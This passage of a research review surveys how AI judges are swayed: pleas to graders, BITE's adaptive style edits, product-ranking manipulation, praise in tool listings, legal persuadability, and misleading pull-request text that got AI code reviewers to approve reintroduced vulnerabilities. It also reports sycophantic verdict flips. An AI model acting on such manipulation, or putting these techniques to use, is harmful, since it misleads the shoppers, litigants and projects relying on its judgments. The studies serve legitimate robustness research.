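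Strongly worsening measurements raised the model's estimate by 45 points on average, and strongly improving ones lowered it by 26. A failure to read new evidence therefore doesn't explain why the estimate stayed steady in the neutral case.

But the "neutral evidence" was a message that no new measurements were available. People also handled the equivalent message well in Albertazzi and colleagues' experiment. Such a message doesn't test whether a model can recognise an irrelevant detail without being told it is irrelevant. The evidence also arrived in sequence, as it did for LaBella and Koehler's participants, whereas a padded report presents the damaging and harmless details together.

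The model's previous estimate also helped keep its answers stable. In a separate test, Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's data the same and changed only the previous estimate. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 points, an anchoring index of about 0.33. A model that relies on its earlier answer will look steady when it receives no new information, whether or not it can recognise neutral evidence.

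Across eight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, seeing the previous assessment increased the average error by 0.4 to 3.6 points. Warning Qwen3-8B that the earlier assessment might be wrong or outdated slightly reduced that assessment's influence, but made the estimates a little less accurate.

The other contrary result comes from *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. Its 13 judges, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified user requests as safe or unsafe. In one condition, each request came with an explanation of a term from a different request. These explanations caused no notable drop in the judges' F1 scores, which combine the share of unsafe requests a judge catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct.

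Some individual verdicts still changed when the judges received extra context. On a set of 779 requests in four languages, the judges kept over 70% of their verdicts. Changes in opposite directions can leave an average score almost the same, as in Xie and Alanwar's batches. The average is therefore a poor guide to how easily the one verdict a seller or claimant cares about might flip.

The judges also kept some verdicts that new information should have changed. When the researchers altered the safety policy, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on the multilingual set, although more than 15% should have changed under the new policies. Correct explanations of recent slang improved their average F1 score by 0.06, so they did use some of the added context. Still, some of their resistance to irrelevant text may come from a general tendency to keep the same verdict, which would also make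 them less responsive to good evidence.

The amount of text differed too, and a stray definition beside a short request is much easier to set aside than thousands of tokens of plausible detail. Neither study tested the padded pump report, in which the judge must work out which fact is damaging and which are harmless. To test that, a researcher could add neutral details one at a time to a case with a known answer and check whether the estimate stays at 69% or falls as the averaging table predicts.

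### When repetition counts as new evidence

Padding can also be repeated material. Suppose a report about a product is right 65% of the time, whichever answer is true. One report has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. Three independent reports that agree have a combined ratio of about 6.4, which raises even odds to a probability of 86%. If the second and third reports are copies of the first, the probability should be only 65%, and a judge that still answers 86% has counted the same evidence three times.

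Reports can also overlap only in part, as when three reviewers test the same sample separately. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built 2,976 small problems, each with two sources that give three reports apiece. Each report has a 65% chance of being right. The researchers varied the overlap by changing how strongly errors in reports from the same source were correlated, and they could calculate the exact answer to every problem. For three agreeing reports from one source, the table shows how many independent reports they should count as and the weight Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them.

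| Correlation | Correct weight | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.00 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 |
| 1 (copies) | 1.00 | 2.91 |

Haiku counted three copies almost as if they were three independent reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were nearly exact, with weights within 0.01 of the correct ones at the two middle levels. GPT-6 Luna made the opposite error from Haiku at those levels, giving the three reports weights of only 0.67 and 0.78 and staying too close to the prior. Averaging would produce this underweighting, but a general tendency to stay near the prior could equally explain it.

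Opus and Sol did some reasoning before answering, while Haiku and Luna had reasoning switched off, so differences between the two pairs could come from the models or from this setting. The prompts also included the reliability, the shared sources and the correlation, so the test measured whether a model could use this information, not whether it could spot a copy without being told.

Telling a model to count each source once doesn't always help. Shao and colleagues told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. This reduced Haiku's error when the other reports were copies but increased it when they were independent. Opus and Sol were nearly exact without the instruction, but following it on independent reports produced a typical error of about 21 percentage points. A seller could exploit such a rule by getting several independent complaints filed under one source.

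In a medical study, *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of repeated evidence and irrelevant text. Nine models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi-K2.6 and several from the Qwen3 family, received 1,050 real cases, one observation at a time. After each observation, a model could either wait or submit a diagnosis, which ended the case.

The researchers inserted a repeated observation in one version of a case and irrelevant text in another. Neither insertion adds information, so the model's next response should be the same in both versions. The responses differed in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons, depending on the model. These rates don't show which insertion caused the difference, or whether repetition made the models more confident.

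The order of the evidence also mattered. When Feng and colleagues rearranged the observations that came before the point where the evidence was sufficient for a diagnosis, 29% to 53% of the final outcomes changed. In cases that reached that point under both orders, the models assigned similar probabilities to the possible diagnoses, but the outcomes still often differed. A judge can therefore assign stable probabilities and still reach different decisions, particularly when it can choose when to stop reading.

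Someone can make a language model give evidence more weight by splitting it into several records, without adding a word. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Mistral-7B 160 words from a single document, either as one record or as four. Splitting the text raised the models' preference for the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging 160 words from four separate sources into one record lowered that preference by 9 to 32 points.

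The researchers repeated the test with the same headings, the same six slots and the same total length, so that only the number of slots holding the text changed. Splitting the text still increased its influence in every comparison. In another test, with invented products, four texts restated the same three facts in different styles. The effect of splitting then varied between models and sometimes reversed, so a seller couldn't rely on it.

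A judge that averages evidence can also count the same evidence more than once. Suppose one record favours a product with a likelihood ratio of 2 and another counts against it with a ratio of 1/2. Together they leave even odds unchanged. If the seller splits the favourable record into four and the judge gives each part the full ratio of 2, the geometric average rises to about 1.5 and the probability to 60%. A judge that multiplied the ratios would reach 89%. Averaging limits the gain from repetition but doesn't remove it, and it also lets the seller dilute the unfavourable record.

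To correct for repetition, a judge has to know which records share an origin. Liu and colleagues prove that no method can always work this out from the text alone if differently grouped sources could have produced the same text. The same four favourable reviews, for instance, might come from four customers or from one marketing agency. A marketplace that knows which accounts posted the reviews can give the judge information that the text doesn't contain.

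## Can sellers, litigants and the authors of graded work sway a model that judges them?

Students, sellers and lawyers write part of what a model reads when it judges their essays, products or cases. So does an agency that posts four reviews of its client's product. All of them want a particular verdict, and they can try to get it with ordinary prose.

How much the words of a seller, litigant or author should count depends on the setting. A plea attached to a maths solution should count for nothing, while a product description should count for the facts in it. A legal argument is meant to persuade, so an AI judge that ignored it would be judging badly. Research on the security of LLM judges is still young. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) went through 863 works for *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* and selected only 45 to review, some of which use judges as a defence instead of studying attacks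 on them.

### Pleading with a grader

A grader that has checked a wrong maths solution should give it the same mark whatever its author says about it. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can You Trick the Grader?* on 14 judges from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families. GPT-4o wrote solutions with deliberate errors to questions from six benchmarks, from school arithmetic to college maths. The judges scored each solution from 0 to 5, first alone and then with one of seven kinds of plea added.

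An author can appeal to consistency by claiming that the judge has approved similar reasoning before, to reciprocity by asking the judge to repay the author's effort, or to identity by suggesting that a model built for logic will naturally agree. The other four techniques are to claim an expert's approval, claim that most people agree, flatter the judge, and ask for pity. The table gives the percentage change in score for four of the judges, averaged over the six benchmarks.

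| Plea | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 72B | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | +2.4 | +4.0 | +4.9 | +1.7 |
| Reciprocity | +2.1 | +2.6 | +2.6 | +1.6 |
| Identity | +1.5 | +1.1 | +4.6 | 0.0 |
| Expert authority | +1.4 | +0.9 | +4.6 | −1.0 |
| Flattery | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.5 | −1.1 |
| Majority | +1.4 | −0.4 | +0.6 | −4.5 |
| Pity | +0.8 | −1.7 | −1.2 | −1.8 |

The paper's headline figure of 8% comes from a single combination. When GPT-3.5-turbo read consistency pleas on one set of competition problems, the average score rose from 3.88 to 4.19. Most of the other rises were around a tenth of a point or less. GPT-4o's scores rose in 14 of the 42 combinations of plea and benchmark and fell in the other 28.

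Giving a lower mark to an author who pleads is not always an error, because people who submit wrong solutions may plead more often than people who submit right ones. Some of the change may also come from adding any sentence at all, since the comparison was with a solution that had nothing added.

Larger models were not consistently harder to sway. Consistency pleas swayed Qwen2.5 72B more than the 14B version, but claims of authority swayed it less. Hwang and colleagues also found that pleas raised scores more often with Llama 3.1 70B than with its 8B version, although the tiny Llama 3.2 1B was among the easiest to sway. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a wider set of 12 biases, several of which strongly affected Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All of these models are now old.

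In further tests on Qwen2.5 14B, a plea that combined consistency with identity raised the model's scores by an average of 7.8%, about three times the effect of consistency alone. When the judge compared two solutions instead of scoring one, adding a consistency plea to a solution raised its win rate from 36% to 42%. The other solution's win rate hardly changed, while ties fell from 23% to 17.5%, so the plea mostly helped in cases that the judge would otherwise have called ties. Asking the judge to reason step by step tended to make it more susceptible, because it often worked the persuasive language into its justification.

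### Learning what a judge likes

An organisation could remove pleas from submissions before grading them, but it can't remove style, because every answer has one. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) introduces BITE, a program that learns which changes of style raise a particular judge's score without changing the answer's meaning.

BITE keeps a small pool of the best-scoring versions of an answer. In each round, it takes one of these versions at random and picks one of eight style edits, such as changing the length or tone. A helper model makes the edit, the judge scores the result, and BITE uses the change in score to update its estimate of how well that edit works on that kind of answer.

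It picks the edit with the highest value of

estimated gain + α × uncertainty,

where α sets how willing it is to experiment. Suppose it expects a longer answer to gain 0.4 points, with an uncertainty of 0.1, and a warmer tone to gain 0.2 points, with an uncertainty of 0.5. With α = 1 the totals are 0.5 and 0.7, so BITE tries the warmer tone, about which it has more to learn. As results come in, the uncertainties shrink and the choice settles on whatever has worked. This makes BITE an adaptive attacker, one that tests attempts against a copy of the system and revises them before the real one.

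With 25 tries per answer, BITE raised scores on chatbot benchmarks by an average of 1.3 to 2.0 points, depending on the judge, and raised the scores of more than 65% of answers. The judges were o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, and they mostly used a scale of 1 to 9. Jailbreak methods with the same 25 tries gained 0.5 to 1.9 points. Prompt injections gained 0.4 to 1.3 points, but had only one try each.

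The researchers also had the same judges review research papers. They compared BITE with a program that only rewrote the text for fluency and clarity, and with one that chose among the eight edits at random.

| Judge | Original | Rewriting for clarity | Random edits | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.67 | 6.84 | 7.31 | 7.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.28 | 6.59 | 7.18 | 7.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.90 | 8.17 | 8.34 | 8.38 |
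| o3-mini | 7.43 | 7.53 | 7.53 | 7.67 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.01 | 6.37 | 6.43 | 6.50 |

The gain was about two points for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini, but half a point or less for the other three judges. Random edits achieved most of the gain for every judge except o3-mini, so trying many versions and keeping the best mattered more than learning what the judge scores highly. Part of the gain may be luck. If a judge's scores for the same text have a standard deviation of half a point, the highest of 25 scores will average about one point above the mean, even if the edits have no effect. Rewriting for clarity alone also raised DeepSeek-R1's score by 1.2 points, and a reviewer may have good reason to reward a clearer paper.

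The style edits also worked on factual questions, where presentation should matter much less. Yang and colleagues then measured which features were associated with higher scores. Nearly all the judges scored longer answers and italics higher, but they differed on other features, such as special characters, which Gemini and Qwen3 rewarded and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 penalised. An answer tuned to one judge therefore often failed to score well with another. An attacker does best with repeated access to the judge that will decide the real case. A review system shared by several conferences would provide that access.

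BITE started from a list of known biases. *Auditing the Judge* describes HUB-J, a method that finds biases from cases where models and people disagree about which answer is better. It then rewrites answers in cases where models and people agree, to see how often each feature reverses the model's choice. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026), the team from Microsoft and Yonsei University drew on 1,830 cases in which every human assessment conflicted with the model's.

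Recasting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed 28.6% of judgments on average, and 39.4% of GPT-4o's. A focus on implementation reversed 19.6%, a professional tone 15.4%, technical jargon 8.3% and a narrative structure 7.9%. In a separate test, changing the length reversed 36.6% of GPT-4o's choices. Harmless paraphrasing flipped 11% to 23% of small models' decisions in the FRAGILE benchmark, so the lower rates here may mostly reflect the ordinary instability of judges. The list and length effects are harder to explain that way. Developers also use such judges to train other models, and EconoTimes notes that those models may therefore learn to write longer, more heavily structured answers.

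### Getting a product to the top of the list

A shopper who asks an AI assistant for the best magnesium supplement often gets an answer based on comparison articles from the web. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* (Alhamoud) presents FramingBench, a benchmark that rewrites such articles using 19 techniques from advertising and communication research while leaving the product specifications unchanged. It covers ten kinds of consumer product and seven models, including Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.4. The rewriting changed every model's product rankings, and the strongest technique put a chosen product first in 76% of cases.

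That 76% is the result for the most effective of 19 techniques, so a typical one has less effect. Even without manipulation, a product would come first 20% of the time if an article compared five equally good ones. A ranking that responds to an article's opinions also isn't always mistaken. An independent reviewer who has used all five products knows things that the specifications leave out, so their enthusiasm is evidence. The same enthusiasm is very weak evidence if the maker of one product paid for the article, and the assistant usually can't tell which kind of article it is reading. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* also finds that defences built for prompt injection largely fail against these techniques, since there is no command to detect.

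Sellers can also try to sway a model by editing their own listings. In *Bias Beware* (2025), Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues added appeals to familiar human biases to product descriptions and measured how this affected models' recommendations. These edits could raise or lower a product's recommendation rate, so a seller who copies what works on people may get fewer recommendations.

Earlier attacks were cruder. *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* (2024) inserted a specially constructed string of text into a product page, which moved a product the model had not been recommending to the top of its recommendations. A shop can look for odd strings and hidden commands, but looking for persuasive sales copy would flag most of the catalogue.

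*Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) used text that reads more naturally. It took products from the end of the list a model had retrieved, which the model almost never recommended, and added text in the style of a review or of step-by-step reasoning. This put them first about 80% of the time, across 15 product categories. Reasoning worked better on GPT-4o and Claude 4, and reviews worked better on Gemini 2.5 and Grok 3, so a seller gains by knowing which model the customer uses, as with BITE.

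Agents that browse a shop on their own also respond strongly to small cues. The MIT Media Lab ran over 80,000 experiments with 17 shopping agents and found that product order, ratings, prices and nudges largely determined the agents' choices, but influenced people far less. Prices and ratings are real information, so only part of that sensitivity is a weakness. The agents also treated a stated preference, such as a tight budget, almost as a fixed rule, which suggests that sellers have less influence over an agent when the shopper says exactly what they want.

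Most evidence from outside the laboratory concerns what sellers are learning to do, which marketers call generative engine optimisation, by analogy with search engine optimisation. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, told readers that visibility in AI answers is easy to game, citing a Columbia University study in which researchers rewrote Amazon listings and measured how GPT-4o ranked them. The University of Illinois' *How to Test Whether Your Product Descriptions Influence AI Shopping Recommendations* advises sellers to fix the query and the competing products, record a baseline, change one type of content at a time and ask several models repeatedly. An adaptive attacker would follow the same sound experimental method. Neither source documents a customer who got a worse product because of these techniques.

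### Advertising to software agents

AI agents choose tools as well as products. An agent that needs to get a weather forecast or send an email may look for a tool in a registry, a public list where providers describe their own tools. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, wrote pairs of listings that differed in one respect and had OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini pick one tool for each request.

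Combining four kinds of uncheckable praise (a superlative, a claim of popularity, an unnamed expert's endorsement and a promise of happy users) raised a tool's share from 53% to 96% with nano and from 47% to 90% with mini. A superlative alone did about as well as a verifiable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast. In application areas that Wang held back for a final test, the combined praise still added 35 percentage points with nano and 31 with mini, but no single kind of praise had a clear effect.

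These swings seem larger than the error behind them. When two tools do the same job, a very slight preference can decide every choice an agent makes between them, without harming the user. When the listings were identical, for example, both models favoured whichever tool came first by about 72 points.

Harm is clearer when the praised tool can't do the job. If the tool lacked the region or language that the request needed, neither model ever chose it, no matter how much praise it had. But if its numerical limit was too low, such as a limit on file size or recipients, praise raised nano's choice of it from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21%. The errors were most common when the agent had to convert units. With a 300 MB file to handle, nano chose a tool limited to 5 MB over one limited to 2 GB in 80% of trials with praise and 50% without it.

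Praise seems to interfere with reading the number. Without praise, nano chose the capable tool about equally often whether the limits appeared in a sentence (84%) or in a separate field (88%). With praise, those rates fell to 49% for a sentence and 75% for a field.

An earlier, exploratory experiment compared five models. Its sales text was longer and included words that hinted at the tool's ability, so its figures are better for comparing models than for measuring the effect of praise alone. The last column comes from a test in which the praised tool returned 5 search results and the other tool returned 10.

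| Model | Chose the sales-heavy listing (%) | Lead of the first-listed tool (points) | Chose the praised tool with fewer results (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95 | +60 | 98 |
| o4-mini | 92 | +73 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 82 | +94 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 81 | +60 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68 | −59 | 28 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least swayed by sales text, and it favoured the second listing while the others favoured the first. But it chose a praised tool with the wrong coverage in 18% of trials, an error that DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini never made.

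Wang also explains why providers will keep praising their tools. Praise multiplies a tool's odds of being chosen by κ, which was about 23 for nano. If two tools are equal and neither carries praise, each gets 50% of the traffic. If only one carries praise, its share rises to κ/(1 + κ) = 23/24, or about 96%. If the rival already uses praise, adding it raises a provider's share from 4% to 50%. Either way the gain is about 46 points, so praise is worth adding unless it costs more than 92% of the value of an equal share of the traffic. Once both providers have added it, their shares return to 50% and each has paid for the copy.

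An agent that reasoned well would remove this incentive by ignoring praise that any provider can add for free.

### When the judge is supposed to be persuaded

Courts are a harder case, because a fair decision requires hearing both sides. Suttle and Lillis (2026) point out in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* that hearing the parties means little if nothing they say can move the judge. A judge who never changes their mind is therefore a bad judge, but so is one who always sides with the more convincing advocate, because the parties are entitled to the judge's own decision on the merits.

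To see where models fall between these failings, they took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments between them, half for each side. Then 20 judge set-ups each read the facts of a case and one argument from each side, written by different advocates, and named a winner.

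Each advocate was assigned a side at random, so each would win half the time if the judge ignored the arguments. If two advocates win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of their *n* contests, the judge's persuadability is |*m*₁ − *m*₂|/2*n*. A value of 0 means the choice of advocate made no difference, and 0.5 means the same advocate always won. The judges' average scores across all pairs of advocates ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate won 58% to 70% of the time. For the most unequal pair, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won 63% to 91% of the time.

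A low score can mean that the judge has a firm view of the case, or that it can't tell a good argument from a bad one and is choosing almost at random. Suttle and Lillis used two further tests to distinguish these explanations. In one, they swapped the order of the parties and their arguments. In the other, they first asked for a verdict without any arguments, then gave the judge the facts again with a single argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite verdict.

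| Judge | Stronger advocate wins, most unequal pair (%) | Verdict changed when the order was swapped (%) | Verdict changed after a one-sided argument (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67 | 11 | 7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72 | 17 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 | 18 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (chat) | 90 | 16 | 76 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82 | 26 | 93 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 72 | 35 | 75 |
| GPT-5-nano | 63 | 58 | 82 |

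The figures for the first three judges and Qwen3-32B are for their higher reasoning settings, and GPT-5-nano's are for its lowest. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro in the two follow-up tests.

GPT-5-nano had the lowest persuadability, but swapping the order changed its verdict 58% of the time, compared with about half the time for a judge that tossed a coin. It also gave way to most one-sided arguments. Gemini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 seldom gave way to such arguments, so their resistance is more likely to come from their own analysis of the case. DeepSeek was fairly consistent when the order changed, so it could tell the advocates apart, but its verdicts still depended heavily on what they argued.

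Even for the best of these judges, the order of the arguments decided about one verdict in nine. For most of the 20 set-ups, that is much more than would be expected from chance, because they usually gave the same verdict when they read a case repeatedly with no arguments.

The way an argument is presented also affects whether a model changes its verdict. When the conversation also contained Claude Sonnet 4.5's own earlier verdict, the share of verdicts it changed rose from 11% to 55%. If the earlier verdict had acted as an anchor, that share should have fallen, as it did for GPT-5.1, from 17% to 11%. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's behaviour to sycophancy, the tendency of a model to go along with its user. When the prompt contains two opposing advocates, the model has no single user to please, so a test with one persuader can misrepresent how it would do in court.

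### Skill or substance?

A stronger advocate ought to win more often when it gives the judge better reasons, such as a relevant precedent, but not when it only makes the same points in better prose.

Suttle and Lillis tried to separate the two by giving the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case, which had persuaded at least some of the appeal judges. In each of eight contests, an advocate model with the summary faced the same model without it and won more often. If the summary made no difference, the probability of that result would be about 0.4%, so the content of an argument has some effect. The effect was small. The win rates ranged from 51% to 68%, and only the highest was statistically significant on its own.

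Giving the summary to both advocates narrowed the gap between strong and weak ones slightly in 14 of the 20 set-ups, and never by a significant amount. It should have closed much of the gap if content were the whole explanation. The stronger advocates may have kept most of their advantage through rhetorical skill, but they may also have chosen and developed their points better, which is a legitimate reason to find them convincing.

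Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, each pair written for the same side of the same case, and chose the argument they thought more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, not far above the 90 expected from guessing. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the models did, but the models consistently ranked GPT-4o last and neither graduate did. The graduates' choices therefore don't settle whether the models ranked GPT-4o last because its arguments were weaker or because of something about its style.

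Some factors that swayed the judges have no obvious legal justification. The reasoning version of Qwen3-8B sided 59% of the time with the advocate who made more separate points, while Gemini 3 Pro on its lower reasoning setting did so 43% of the time. A litigant who knew which model would decide the case could split or merge points to suit it.

Human judges also hear lawyers of unequal skill, and the study doesn't measure how often the better lawyer wins in front of them. This makes it hard to say whether a 70% win rate for the stronger advocate is too high. AI advocates could even reduce the inequality if both parties had access to the same one, since the advantage would cancel out, as praise does when every seller uses it. But a party relying on GPT-4o against GPT-5.1 would still lose nine times out of ten with DeepSeek as the judge, whichever side it was on.

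## How have such attacks fared against AI code reviewers and malware analysts?

Security review is a good test of judgment manipulation because a program either has a particular security hole or it doesn't. Researchers can take a vulnerability that developers have already fixed, show a model the faulty code, and change only the text around it.

A programmer who wants to change a shared project submits a pull request, which combines the edited code with a title and a description. The code may also contain comments, which are notes for people that the computer ignores. The programmer under review usually writes all of this text. It can help a reviewer understand the change, so projects have good reason to show it to a model.

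### Telling a reviewer that the code is safe

*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) first ran a controlled test of six models on 497 files from open-source projects, 247 with a known vulnerability and 250 in which developers had fixed one. Each model judged every file under five prompts. One was neutral, two suggested that the file was vulnerable, and two suggested that it was safe. The stronger prompt in each pair named a type of vulnerability and asserted that it was present or absent.

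The suggestion that a file was vulnerable had little effect on most models, because they already flagged nearly every file. The strong suggestion that it was safe had a large effect. The table shows the percentage of files that each model flagged as vulnerable.

| Model | Vulnerable files, neutral prompt | Vulnerable files, told safe | Fixed files, neutral prompt | Fixed files, told safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
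| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2 | 3.6 | 96.8 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4 | 8.5 | 68.4 | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8 | 53.8 | 95.2 | 49.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4 | 75.5 | 95.7 | 54.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5 | 79.4 | 92.8 | 66.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7 | 88.8 | 88.0 | 71.2 |

GPT-4o-mini's detections fell from 240 to nine, while Claude Opus 4.5 lost only 7 percentage points, which was not a significant drop. But most of these models could barely tell vulnerable files from fixed ones even under the neutral prompt. GPT-4o-mini flagged almost every file under that prompt, fixed or not, and almost none when told that the files were safe. When the researchers compared the models' explanations with the real fixes, they found that 46% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 71% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of the correct flags under the neutral prompt described some other problem. Some of the flags on fixed files were valid,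 since about a quarter of a sample of 240 pointed to a different bug that really existed.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 distinguished vulnerable files from fixed ones better when told that the files were safe. The gap between its flag rates for the two grew from about 2 percentage points to 21. The prompt named the type of vulnerability, which may have helped the model know what to look for.

In this test, the suggestion was part of the model's instructions, which an outside contributor doesn't normally write. The test therefore measures how easily the models are swayed, not how well a real attack would work.

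### More willing to flag, but no better at detecting

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of cue on eight newer models. Each cue had a reassuring and an alarming version. For example, the code's author was a senior security engineer or a new junior developer, and an earlier automated check had passed or failed the code. Some framing cues stressed either the benefit of passing safe code or the harm of missing a vulnerability. Others asked the model either to confirm that the code followed security guidelines or to find violations of them.

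Susceptibility here means the difference in detection rate between the two versions, as a share of the model's rate under a neutral prompt. It averaged 33.2% for framing, 23.5% for anchoring on the earlier check, and 18.4% for the author's prestige. At the average for framing, a model that finds 60% of vulnerabilities under a neutral prompt would have detection rates about 20 percentage points apart under the two framings.

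Every model found more vulnerabilities under the alarming framing, but some reacted to the other cues in reverse. GPT-5.2 flagged more of the vulnerable code when it was attributed to the senior security engineer. It passed nine vulnerable functions under both the neutral prompt and the junior developer's name but flagged them under the engineer's. It identified the real fault in only two of the nine, and in five its explanation was clearly wrong.

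On 435 pairs of vulnerable and fixed C and C++ functions, cues that raised or lowered detections moved false alarms in the same direction by about the same number of points (the fitted slope was 0.994). The cues shifted the models' threshold for flagging code but barely changed how well they told vulnerable code from fixed code.

Here too, the models could barely tell vulnerable functions from safe ones to begin with. Of the functions they flagged, only 49–55% were vulnerable, compared with 50% of all the functions. If a model can barely tell two versions of a function apart, any cue that affects its verdict on one will affect its verdict on the other about equally. The result therefore can't show how the same cues would affect a reviewer that could tell the versions apart.

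A threshold shift can also be reasonable. If junior developers do write more vulnerable code, a careful reviewer should flag more of it and accept some extra false alarms. Shahriar and colleagues reply that a closer look at safe code would find nothing, so the extra false alarms show that the models were using the label as a shortcut. That criticism is fair if the reviewer can tell whether code is safe by reading it, but less fair if it has to guess. A shift caused by the framing cues is harder to defend, because no security reviewer should need a reminder that missing a vulnerability can have serious consequences.

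The researchers then placed reassuring cues in a simulated pull request. The pull request included the name of a respected maintainer, a remark about the cost of false alarms and a list of checks that the code had supposedly passed. They didn't tune these cues to a particular model. The table gives the percentage of previously detected vulnerabilities that each model then passed as safe.

| Model | Author | Framing | Earlier checks | All three |
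|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.5 | 76.9 | 67.4 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 23.4 | 63.5 | 42.5 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33.1 | 91.9 | 52.7 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 14.7 | 89.8 | 28.3 | 88.7 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 4.5 | 50.3 | 49.4 | 74.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.0 | 25.1 | 5.9 | 45.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.2 | 31.7 | 10.3 | 33.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0 | 33.0 | 17.0 | 15.8 |

Adding more cues usually helped the attacker, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less affected by all three together than by any one alone. The baseline was code with no accompanying text, so the figures also include any effect an ordinary, honest description would have had. The models judged one function at a time and had at most ten words to explain each verdict. A reviewer that can search the rest of the project might do better.

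### Fixed claims often fail

An earlier study, Thornton's *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (2026), found almost no effect from misleading text. Thornton wrote 100 short programs with one vulnerability each and added comments designed to hide it. Some comments cited invented security reviews, and others said that another part of the system handled the risk.

Claude Opus 4.6 found 95% of the vulnerabilities without comments and 94% with them. GPT-5.2 went from 93% to 92%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 92%. DeepSeek Chat improved from 89% to 93%, while Perplexity's Sonar Pro fell from 96% to 92%. Three open models (Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B) started much lower, at 53–72%, and changed by 5 points or less. None of the eight changes was statistically significant.

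This rules out large effects more convincingly than small ones. Under the statistical test Thornton used, at least six verdicts must change for the result to be significant, even if they all change in the same direction. If the comments really hid five vulnerabilities in every 100 and revealed none, a sample of this size would show a significant effect only about 38% of the time. If they hid ten, it would show one about 94% of the time. The paper's own estimates of the test's power are higher, but they treat the expected number of changed verdicts as certain.

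The programs were also fairly easy for the stronger models, which found about nine in ten of the vulnerabilities unaided. Shahriar and colleagues found that cues about the author had about half as much effect when a vulnerability had a recognisable pattern as when the model had to reason about the program's behaviour. Thornton's study included no safe programs, so it couldn't measure false alarms. Most importantly, nobody revised the comments after seeing how a model responded.

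Fixed claims also failed in the second part of Alexopoulos and colleagues' study, which used real review tools. The researchers prepared pull requests that undid the fixes for 33 known vulnerabilities in 20 open-source projects. Claude Code, a general coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, reviewed 17 of them, and CodeRabbit, a specialised commercial reviewer, reviewed the other 16. The projects' own records contained the original fixes, so a reviewer that checked them could discover that the change reintroduced an old vulnerability.

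When the pull requests listed only the changed files, Claude Code rejected 16 of its 17 and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of its 16. CodeRabbit accepted the other three because of a bug in its system. The researchers then added stock claims about the author's authority, the correctness of the code and the purpose of the change, alone and in combination. These claims reversed none of Claude Code's rejections and only one of CodeRabbit's, and CodeRabbit rejected that pull request in all five repeat reviews.

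Some claims backfired. Claude Code accepted one change with the plain description but rejected it when the description misstated its purpose, because the code did the opposite of what was described. In another case, it remarked that security engineers wouldn't need to assert their credentials in code comments. An unsupported claim, like the pleas to a grader, can be a reason for suspicion.

### Attackers who can rehearse

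The results were very different when an adaptive attacker wrote the descriptions. The attacker, a language model, argued for each change in detail rather than making general claims, and it revised its arguments after a rejection. Its first versions won approval for 15 of the 33 changes, and its revisions brought the total to 32. Four of the 33 had already passed with a plain description, so the attack reversed 28 of 29 rejections.

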